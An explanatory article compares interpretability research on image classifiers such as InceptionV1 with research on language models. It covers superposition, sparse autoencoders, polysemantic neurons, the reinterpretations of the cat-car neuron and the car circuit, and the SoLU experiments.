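# Interpretability findings in image models and in language models compared

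## The two kinds of network and what is being compared

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, little by little to improve the outputs, so no engineer decides what any particular part is for. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the task to recovering source code from a compiled program.

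Until about 2020, researchers did much of their interpretability work on networks that classify photographs. Since then they have turned mostly to language models, and the findings seemed to disagree. Many single units in image networks appeared to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but such units looked rare in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues asked in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) why some models have many such units and others almost none. Any answer depends on what counts as a unit, because the two kinds of network work differently inside.

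### A convolutional layer

Researchers have studied InceptionV1 more closely than any other image network. It is a convolutional network, or CNN, that won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A photograph enters the network as a grid with three numbers at each position (red, green and blue). Each layer turns one grid into another, which has one number at each position for each of the layer's channels.

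To compute one channel at one position, the layer takes a small window of the previous grid, say 5 by 5 positions, multiplies each number in the window by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In symbols, channel j at position p has the value

a_j(p) = ReLU( b_j + Σ_i Σ_d w_ij(d) · x_i(p + d) ),

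where i runs over the channels of the previous layer and d over the offsets inside the window. The weights w_ij(d) do not depend on p. The network therefore applies the same weights to every patch of the image, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) puts the number of evaluations of each neuron at hundreds per image. A "neuron" in a CNN is the channel, and its values at different positions are repeated uses of one neuron.

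A neuron in one layer is connected to a neuron in the next by a small grid of weights that a person can look at. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read these grids directly. When the earlier neuron fires at the upper left of the window, it excites the later neuron if the upper-left weight is positive and inhibits it if that weight is negative.

### A transformer layer

Language models are transformers that work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The model then runs a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the vector at a position is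 the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. A final matrix converts the last vector into a score for each possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position i, a head computes a set of proportions A_ij, which fix how much to take from each position j, and adds to the stream at i the vector

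h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j.

The proportions determine where the information comes from, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. A head does not apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate of its output separately, so it contains no neurons in the sense used here. Attention heads are an additional kind of unit with no counterpart in a convolutional network.

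The MLP layer works at each position separately. From the stream vector r it computes hidden values φ(W_in r), where φ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU applied to each value separately, and it adds W_out φ(W_in r) to the stream. Each hidden value belongs to one neuron. The neuron's row of W_in determines what makes it fire, and its column of W_out is a fixed vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its value. Many recent models use a gated version, SwiGLU, in which the neuron's value is the product of two linear functions of r, one of them first passed through a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons of this type. When such a neuron's value is negative, it subtracts a multiple of its vector from the stream.

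A channel in a CNN and a hidden unit in an MLP are each one set of weights that the network reuses at every position, but they connect to the rest of the network differently. A CNN neuron receives the neurons of the previous layer directly, including those at neighbouring positions. An MLP neuron receives only the residual stream at its own token, so any information it receives about the rest of the text has come through attention. Its output reaches later neurons only after mixing with everything else in the stream, which has many more neurons writing to it than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues (2021) count about 100 neurons per dimension before layer 25 of a 50-layer model.

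### Features, directions and privileged axes

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at some angle or the topic of a text. No one has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* discusses several and uses one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Its authors admit that this definition is slightly circular. Olah said in his talk that he had no compelling definition either.

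Most of the research assumes that features correspond to directions. The values of a layer's units form a vector. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x_1, x_2, …, that vector is x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where W_i is the direction of feature i. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A neuron that responds to a single property is the special case in which the feature's direction runs along that neuron's axis.

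Whether the axes deserve attention depends on the architecture. Rotating the residual stream and applying the opposite rotation to every matrix that takes input from it would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so no axis of the stream has a special role by design. The output of a ReLU layer, however, depends on the axes. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. CNN channels and MLP neurons have one, and by design the residual stream does not, so it makes more sense to ask what a neuron means than what the 300th coordinate of the stream means. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates trained transformers whose stream axes nevertheless have some special significance,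 and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make a computation hard to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

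### Superposition, with five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents five features, their directions must overlap. The most even arrangement is a regular pentagon of vectors of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the layer's vector and that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, each reading is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and feature 1's. Feature 1 reads 1. The other four features are absent, but its two neighbours in the pentagon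 read cos 72° = 0.309 and the two far features read cos 144° = −0.809.

These false readings are the interference. The ReLU alone removes the negative ones. To remove the positive ones, the network adds a bias of −0.309 before the ReLU, which brings both neighbours to zero but also lowers feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.691. Trained networks compensate by lengthening the vectors. In the pentagon, a squared length of 1.447 with a bias of −0.447 brings feature 1 back to 1 and keeps its neighbours at 0, though a feature present at a strength below 0.309 still reads 0.

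All of this assumed one feature at a time. The same arithmetic, with unit vectors and the bias of −0.309, gives the following readings when more are present:

| Features present at strength 1 | Reading of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

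When neighbouring features are present together, both happen to be recovered, because each one's interference makes up for what the bias subtracts. When features 1 and 3 are present together, both disappear and the layer outputs feature 2, which is absent. When all five are present, the vectors cancel and no feature can be recovered.

So the scheme is worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. If each of the five features appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 2% of all inputs, which is one in ten of the inputs that contain any feature. If each appears in half of inputs, two or more appear together in 81% of all inputs.

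Training finds the same trade-off without help. The toy network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. With features that were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU this never happens, whatever the sparsity. The training loss of the purely linear network behaves like

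Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Storing another feature lowers the first sum, but any overlap raises the second, and once the dimensions run out the exchange is never worth making.

An n-dimensional space has only n directions exactly at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a high-dimensional space can hold many more features than the two-dimensional case suggests. Recovering those features is a separate problem from storing them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, whereas a method that searches for a sparse solution can work with a width proportional to that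 number.

The pentagon also shows how superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. If feature 1 lies on the horizontal axis and that axis is treated as a neuron, the neuron takes the value 1 for feature 1 and 0.309 for features 2 and 5, even if the three are unrelated. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defends this distinction because people kept treating the two words as synonyms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were no more features than neurons, and it still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

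### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network trained to reconstruct the activations of the first. Given an activation vector a, the SAE computes a list of coefficients f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e), usually with many more entries than a, and then rebuilds the vector as â = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises the error |a − â|² plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty drives most of them to zero, so the SAE reconstructs each activation from a few directions in its large dictionary, the columns of W_d. With enough samples from the pentagon, an SAE with five coefficients could recover the five original directions.

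*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the first papers to apply dictionary learning to language models, found that the learned features scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than directions from other methods. Dictionary methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, which weakens this result as evidence for superposition.

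### From InceptionV1 to language models

A project at OpenAI shaped the subject. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons of InceptionV1, and in 2020 they argued that neurons and the weights between them are mostly understandable. They already used the word "superposition", for a car feature that one layer represents in its own neuron and the next spreads over neurons that respond mainly to dogs. From 2021, Olah and others at Anthropic extended this work to transformers. They began with attention-only models of at most two layers, partly because they had made much less progress with MLP layers, so this line of work on language models began without neurons. The toy models of superposition followed in 2022. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the reissue of a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits them with starting the effort to decode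 superposition with learned dictionaries, which dominated from 2023. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition had always been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, re-examined the reasons for moving away from neurons in language models.

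### What else differed besides pictures and text

The image and language studies differed in at least five ways besides their subject matter, so subject matter may not explain every difference in their findings.

Architecture is the most obvious difference. Attention and a shared residual stream could change how features map onto neurons regardless of the input. Design matters even among image networks, if Cammarata is right that InceptionV1's design caused much of the tangle in its late layers. The training objective differed too. A classifier needs only the features that separate its categories. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 accordingly has a great many neurons for parts of dogs. A language model has to predict the next token of any text, which makes far more features worth storing, and the toy models suggest that this alone would increase the crowding.

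The networks also differ in size. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine by hand, while *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives 307,000 for GPT-2, a small language model by current standards. Researchers studying language models had to sample neurons or automate the work. But size alone doesn't easily explain messier neurons, because a larger network has more room to give each feature its own neuron. The number of features useful for text would have to grow faster than the number of neurons.

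The tools also changed between the studies. The InceptionV1 group worked mainly by eye, using synthesised images, dataset examples and the weights. By late 2026, AI agents were writing descriptions of neurons and testing them. Differences between the 2020 findings on image neurons and the 2026 findings on language neurons may therefore reflect the tools as well as the networks. Cammarata holds that weak tools made some of InceptionV1's neurons look incoherent when they were not.

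The fifth difference is that people grasp pictures more readily than patterns in text. When a synthesised image shows fur, whiskers and an ear, an explanation comes to mind before anyone has tested it, whereas a reader may overlook a grammatical construction shared by twenty passages that activate the same neuron. This could make image neurons seem to have clearer meanings than they do, or language neurons less clear ones. Olah treats synthesised images as something like variable names, which help researchers keep track of neurons but don't establish what the neurons do.

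Subject matter may still make a large difference, because the theory of superposition depends on how rarely features occur, and that can vary widely. *Curve Detectors*, an article from the InceptionV1 project, reports that curve-detecting neurons fire at 10% of image positions. A feature for one particular person would be present at a tiny fraction of the tokens in ordinary text. If text has many more such rare features than photographs do, the pentagon arithmetic predicts more sharing of neurons in language models even without any other differences. But in the comparison between InceptionV1 and a language model, everything else differed too. A vision transformer comes closer to a controlled test because it uses the language model's architecture to process images, with patches of the image as tokens.

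## Neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1

The best early evidence that single neurons have understandable meanings came from InceptionV1, mostly from the layers nearest the image. The two examples that persuaded many researchers otherwise came from deeper layers of the same model.

### Families in the first five layers

The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons. Researchers at OpenAI looked at all of them, some for only a few minutes, and grouped them into families. The neurons in a family detect small variations of the same thing, often one pattern at a dozen different angles.

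Most neurons in the first layer are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle and in one place. Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, so one fires at dark-to-light edges and the other at light-to-dark edges. Neurons in the second layer add up such pairs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond most strongly to a single long line, and the first detectors for tiny curves and corners appear. The fourth layer has detectors for small circles, for triangles and for the absence of colour. The large weights of an absence-of-colour detector are nearly all negative, so any colour suppresses it. The fifth layer, mixed3b, combines many of these cues to detect the boundaries of objects, and it also has neurons for parted fur, eyes and very small heads.

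High-low frequency detectors respond to a coarse pattern on one side of their window and a fine pattern on the other. They puzzled Olah and colleagues at first, but such a contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also found these detectors, along with curve detectors, in three other image networks of different designs (AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network) and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had compared only a couple of low-level neuron families.

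The researchers sorted the neurons into families by their own judgment, and had low confidence in some of the families. Even in mixed3b, many neurons have no simple description. Naming a neuron after the object it correlates with can also mislead. Neuron 372 in that layer correlates best with cats, but on inspection it seems to detect whiskers pointing left. The first layer is less tidy than in other image networks, and in 2020 the researchers already suspected poor training, though only for that layer. InceptionV1 predates several techniques that help the training signal reach the early layers.

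### Tests of the curve detectors

The curve detectors in layer mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and proposed using the same kinds of argument to test any other neuron.

Researchers studying curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 first synthesised images to excite each neuron as strongly as possible, and the images filled with curves. Because the procedure adds only what raises the neuron's activation, this shows that curves cause the neuron to fire. It doesn't show how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, so the researchers also collected images from ImageNet. Images that excited a neuron strongly contained curves at the expected angle, while those that excited it moderately contained rougher curves or curves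 slightly off that angle.

Photographs of curves also contain other things, so the researchers tested the neurons on computer-drawn curves as well, varying the angle, curvature and background. Each neuron fired only for curves near a particular angle, and it did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. The researchers then took photographs that excited one detector and rotated them. As that detector gradually stopped firing, the detector for the next angle began to fire. A plot of a neuron's response against the angle of the stimulus is called a tuning curve, a standard tool in the neuroscience of vision.

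The other three arguments are based on weights. First, the weights leading into a curve detector form a sensible method for finding curves. Second, the neurons that use its output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Third, handwritten weights reproduce much of the detector's behaviour.

The evidence for the curve detectors was more thorough than for any other neurons in the network. Even so, Olah and colleagues conceded that the tests could have missed a second kind of stimulus that is rare or excites the neurons only weakly. Some of the tests are also laborious for neurons in deeper layers. For a neuron that detects dog heads in any pose, they relied mainly on synthesised images and photographs. They suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog from different angles as a test similar to the drawn curves.

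### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, number 55 in the layer mixed4e, well into the second half of the network. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that some property common to cats and cars might explain this. Images synthesised to activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the researchers saw no subtler feature shared by all three.

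No particular cause was evident from 4e:55 alone. Training might have produced a useless mixture, or the network might have been unable to tell some cats from some cars at that depth. The second example appeared to rule out such explanations.

### A car feature spread over dog neurons

One neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. Its strong connections to the next layer led to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another car detector.

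One layer had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture in the next could not come from an inability to separate them. "Zoom In" concludes that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", and suggests that mixing the two saves the network a neuron. A later layer can still distinguish them as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has four dog neurons, A to D. A terrier sets A and B to 1, a poodle sets C and D to 1, and a car sets A and C to 1. A neuron in a later layer that computes ReLU(A + C − B − D) takes the value 0 for the terrier, 0 for the poodle and 2 for the car. The later neuron recovers the car exactly, even though none of the four neurons is dedicated to cars. With many more features than neurons, the recovery would be imperfect, as in the pentagon.

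The superposition hypothesis grew out of these two examples. Neuron 4e:55 showed that one neuron can respond to unrelated things, and the car circuit suggested how and why this might happen. The mechanism works only if some later neuron has weights that pick out the particular combination of activations, as the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1 do in the example. Otherwise, the network has not stored a car there in any useful sense.

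### Curve detectors missing from the neurons

If superposition was the right explanation, SAEs developed for language models should also work on InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same five early layers that the OpenAI group had sorted by hand. Gorton took the training data from ten positions in each ImageNet image, chosen so that strong activations appeared more often, because most positions in a photograph are background. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as there were neurons.

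Gorton judged each feature by looking at photographs across its whole range of strength, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature seem to respond to fewer kinds of things than it does. Several features were easier to describe than any neuron near them. One responds to gradual changes in brightness, and the OpenAI group had been unable to classify the neuron that contributes most to it. The SAE separated that neuron's activity into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and edges. Another neuron, which detects boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

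The curve detectors were the best test case for the SAE features because so much was already known about these neurons. Gorton generated curves by computer at many angles and radii, following the earlier procedure. Some SAE features closely matched known curve neurons. Olah and colleagues had described those neurons as covering all 360 degrees, but Gorton's plots showed gaps in their coverage, and other SAE features responded to curves at several of the missing angles.

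Gorton also examined neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The OpenAI group had suspected it was polysemantic. The SAE divided the neuron's activity mainly among three features: one for each of the two curves, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on the size of the coefficients. As the penalty rose, the feature that responded to both curves weakened and the two single-curve features grew.

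Gorton presented these findings as examples and did not estimate how common they are. The main SAEs also covered only one branch of each of the two deepest layers. InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches with windows of different sizes, and Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. In a later SAE trained on all of mixed3b, however, many features seemed to spread across several branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch studied. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated.

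### V shapes and front-facing objects

Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, now rejects the usual interpretation of both examples. Two Chinese news reports from 2026 describe how he re-examined them: DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* and 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

On the new reading, 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts have this shape, as do fox faces, some flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, which also excite the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports that two changes of method led to this reading. Cammarata adjusted the image synthesis to follow the path along which real photographs activate the neuron, because the older procedure tended to pick up stray whiskers and fur from a training set full of cats and dogs. He also studied what suppresses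 the neuron most, in addition to what excites it most.

The first change directly undercuts the 2020 argument. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared feature based on synthesised images, but if the whiskers and fur in those images were partly an artefact, the images can't settle the question. The second change is weaker evidence than it may seem. The ReLU outputs 0 for a ball, just as it does for any other image that fails to excite the neuron. The images that suppress 4e:55 give some information about the weights leading into it, but the strength of the suppression doesn't affect later layers.

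Cammarata's team also redescribed the dog neurons. They used AI agents to trace the signal through the circuit and cut connections one at a time. According to 雷峰網, they found that the neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as many of the dogs in ImageNet and cars seen from the front. The signal then passes into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs.

Cammarata's own, simpler objection to the old account is that nothing in the later layers reads the supposed combination. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. Both points fit the new description. A later car neuron can use "facing the camera" as one piece of evidence among several, without recovering "car" from a pattern of dog neurons. In the invented example, no neuron would compute A + C − B − D.

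The revision of the car circuit is better supported than the V shape. The storage account of that circuit makes a definite prediction about later weights, and Cammarata reports that the prediction fails. The V shape is an alternative description of a list of images, including cat legs, which might form an inverted V but might equally excite the neuron for some other reason. Chris Potts of Stanford University, cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), considers the whole essay little more than a hunch.

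### Recursive generalization

Cammarata doesn't claim that every neuron has a single simple trigger. He thinks most neurons that still seem to respond to a mixture of things result from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts training with a narrow response, extends it to something related, and then extends it again from there. In a language model, he found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

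雷峰网 gives an illustrated example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs standing in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli as well. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

Under superposition, two features can share a neuron because they rarely occur together. There are many almost equally good ways to pair features like this, so the pairing reveals almost nothing about them. The grouping is more informative under recursive generalization, where each new response is close to an earlier one and a researcher can recover the links by watching the neuron during training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them develop responses close to their earlier ones.

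Evidence for this explanation may be too easy to find, because people can connect almost any two things in four or five steps. The chain from rapeseed to broccoli by way of dogs looks arbitrary in this way. The explanation needs a comparison case, such as asking the same agents to find chains between randomly chosen pairs of unrelated images and measuring how often they succeed. Tigges and colleagues do something similar for language models by comparing neurons with random directions. Training records offer a better defence, since they show whether the intermediate responses appeared and in which order.

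### A newer architecture and a ten-neuron layer

The last layer of InceptionV1 had long seemed impossible to interpret. According to 雷峰网, researchers estimated that only about 5% of its neurons were readable. Cammarata attributes this to poor tools and to the network's design, which made the later layers overflow. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, he found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

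DeepTech深科技 identifies the improved network as ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Its main relevant difference from InceptionV1 is that it has residual connections, so each block adds its output to a running total, much as transformer blocks do. In InceptionV1, a layer's output replaces the previous grid, so every layer must pass on whatever later layers will need as well as compute anything new. That may be why the late layers overflowed.

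This result shows that unreadable late layers are avoidable in an image classifier, but it is weaker evidence about what made them unreadable. The superposition hypothesis also holds that networks make features overlap when they run short of room, so both accounts predict cleaner neurons if a better architecture relieves that shortage. The overlapping features might also have moved to ConvNeXt's running total, which, like the residual stream of a transformer, has no axes singled out by design. The neurons could then be clean while features still overlap in the running total. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this arrangement in transformers that are close to full capacity, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because compression is needed far more in the stream than in the neurons.

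Experiments with smaller networks are a stronger test of the hypothesis. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Where a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one has several neurons, each for a particular kind. He saw no size below which neurons began to combine unrelated things.

He also reduced InceptionV1's mixed3b layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so no signal could bypass the ten. (雷峰网 describes all 480 as curve neurons, but 480 is the size of the whole layer.) Each of the ten still had a clear description. One responds to curves and rings and replaces ten detectors for particular angles, and two others divide the various kinds of circle between them. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features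 to share a neuron, such sharing should have appeared in this layer.

However, the experiment may be too severe a test of superposition. Superposition helps only when few features are present at once, and curve-detecting neurons fire at about 10% of image positions. If a layer needed 480 features that common, an average position would contain 48 of them. Ten numbers can't represent the strengths of 48 features, whatever directions the network uses. The toy models predict that a network in this situation will drop most features and keep the most useful ones, and the few broad detectors for curves and circles seem to fit that prediction. Cutting a layer with rare features from 480 neurons to, say, 240 would come closer to the conditions under which the theory predicts that features will share neurons. The result is also weaker evidence if the ten-neuron network lost much of its accuracy, because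 a network that no longer separates most categories has fewer features to represent.

The results at different sizes are less affected by this weakness, since a 300-fold range includes moderate shortages as well as extreme ones. They are the best evidence in the vision half of the essay. They still depend on a judgement of what counts as readable, and Cammarata says his counts for language models change with the threshold for "one thing". A neuron for "cars of any kind" plainly passes, but one for "sharp shapes opening outwards" passes only if the judge finds the description natural.

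### One broad feature or two features in one neuron

Olah and colleagues defined a polysemantic feature as one that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. They distinguished it from a feature that legitimately covers several cases, such as the neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. The dispute over 4e:55 depends entirely on what counts as "unrelated", and the definition gives no test for that.

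Some experiments would still give different results under the two readings:

| Experiment on 4e:55 | If it detects V shapes | If cats and cars merely share it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain drawn Vs, with the angle varied | Strong response that falls off smoothly as the angle changes | Weak response |
| Round-faced cats, and car fronts without a V | Weak response | Strong response |
| Tracing the weights into the neuron | Both cats and cars excite it through the same detectors of slanted edges | Cats excite it through fur and whisker detectors, cars through others |
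| Retraining from different random weights | Wherever cats and cars share a neuron, other V shapes share it too | Cats share a neuron with something different each time |

The first of these tests is the most direct, because a drawn V contains nothing but the V. The curve detectors passed the same kind of test in 2020. Fox faces and fireboats are good evidence because they are neither cats nor cars, but a fox's face looks much like a cat's, and a photograph of a fireboat contains water, metal and sky as well as a V.

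The third is less decisive than it looks, because a neuron can have a single meaning despite receiving input through separate pathways, if it is useful for later layers to treat both cases alike. The dog-head neuron, for example, receives left-facing and right-facing heads through two pathways that inhibit each other, and nobody calls it polysemantic. This suggests looking at how later layers use a neuron's output. 4e:55 sends the next layer one number, which is the same kind of signal whether a cat or a car produced it. If later neurons use that number as evidence of shape for cats, cars, foxes and flames alike, then "V detector" is a fair name for 4e:55. If a later cat neuron uses it and other neurons consistently cancel its effect when the cause was a car, the network is treating the car's contribution as interference, as superposition predicts. Shone and Dunlap similarly judge neurons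 in language models by what they contribute to the output as well as by what makes them fire.

The answers might also fall in between. If drawn Vs produced 40% of the response that cat faces do, the neuron would have a real preference for V shapes and an additional one for cats. Calling it one feature or two would be a matter of convenience, and recursive generalization would describe its history better than either label. Because the car circuit failed as an example of storage and the 2020 images are in doubt, 4e:55 is no longer a clear case of two unrelated features sharing a neuron, though it has not yet passed the tests that would show it represents only one.

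### What becomes of the missing curve detectors

Gorton's findings concern early layers, and neither reinterpreted example comes from those layers, so the reinterpretations do not directly challenge the findings. Cammarata's general argument does, because if neurons are already the right units, SAEs should have little to add. 雷峰网 reports that in Cammarata's comparison, the SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons. Gorton found the reverse in several cases, where one neuron split into narrower features.

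The split of the double-curve neuron is the easiest of these to explain without superposition, because the SAE's penalty on its coefficients favours separate directions for separate cases. If the two curves produce activation vectors of length 1 that lie 60 degrees apart, an SAE with a dictionary entry for each curve can reconstruct either one with a single coefficient of 1. With one entry for what the curves share and further entries for how they differ, it needs coefficients of 0.866 and 0.5, which add up to 1.366. The first solution incurs a smaller penalty, and its advantage grows as the penalty is made stronger. Consistent with this, Gorton observed that the double feature shrank under a stronger penalty. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the next layer does with the neuron, so an SAE would still favour the split even if the network treated both curves as one thing, for example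 as two parts of a ring.

SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produce features that look interpretable, perhaps because the structure is already in the data. That a feature looks interpretable is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the network uses it in its computation.

The curve detectors that fill the gaps are harder to explain away. Gorton confirmed them with drawn curves, a test that does not depend on the SAE's penalty, and they belong to a well-established family. A simpler explanation may be that a curve halfway between two detectors weakly activates both, and the SAE learns a separate feature for this joint pattern. Neurons tuned to neighbouring angles would then jointly represent the angle between them, without involving unrelated features. This explanation works for small gaps, but where no curve neuron responds at all, the signal must come from neurons outside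 the family. Gorton reports that some neurons with no clear meaning of their own help represent clear features, which is closer to superposition than anything in the two famous examples.

Gorton did not intervene on the network to test whether it uses the new curve detectors. One such test would be to remove the direction for a missing curve detector from mixed3b. If the circle and spiral neurons in the next layer then responded less to curves at that angle, the network would be using a feature that no single neuron represents. If nothing changed, the new curve detectors would be like the car among the dog neurons, present in the activations but not used by later layers.

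## Neurons in language models

Researchers who examined language models neuron by neuron could describe far less of what they found than the OpenAI group had when it examined InceptionV1 the same way. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues judged that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features. Four measurements from 2022 and 2023 seemed to confirm this, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In autumn 2026, researchers at the start-up Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme measured neurons again and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used newer models, better tools and a different way of counting.

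### Four measurements from 2022 and 2023

Anthropic first tried to change the network itself. In 2022 its researchers replaced the nonlinearity in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(z)_i = z_i · e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is much larger than the others and close to 0 for the rest, so the function favours activity concentrated in a few neurons. With three neurons, the input (3, 0, 0) becomes (2.73, 0, 0) and loses about a tenth of its length. The input (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) has the same length but is spread evenly, and it shrinks to (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), a third of its former length. This pushes training towards giving each feature its own neuron.

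To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, raters read the passages that activated each neuron most, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether a single rule or category covered 80% of them. About 35% of neurons met this standard in ordinary transformers and about 60% in SoLU models, which predicted text about equally well. However, the SoLU models needed an extra step that rescales the layer's output and can amplify small values, so overlapping features could still pass through weak activations that the raters never saw. The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features clearer by hiding others.

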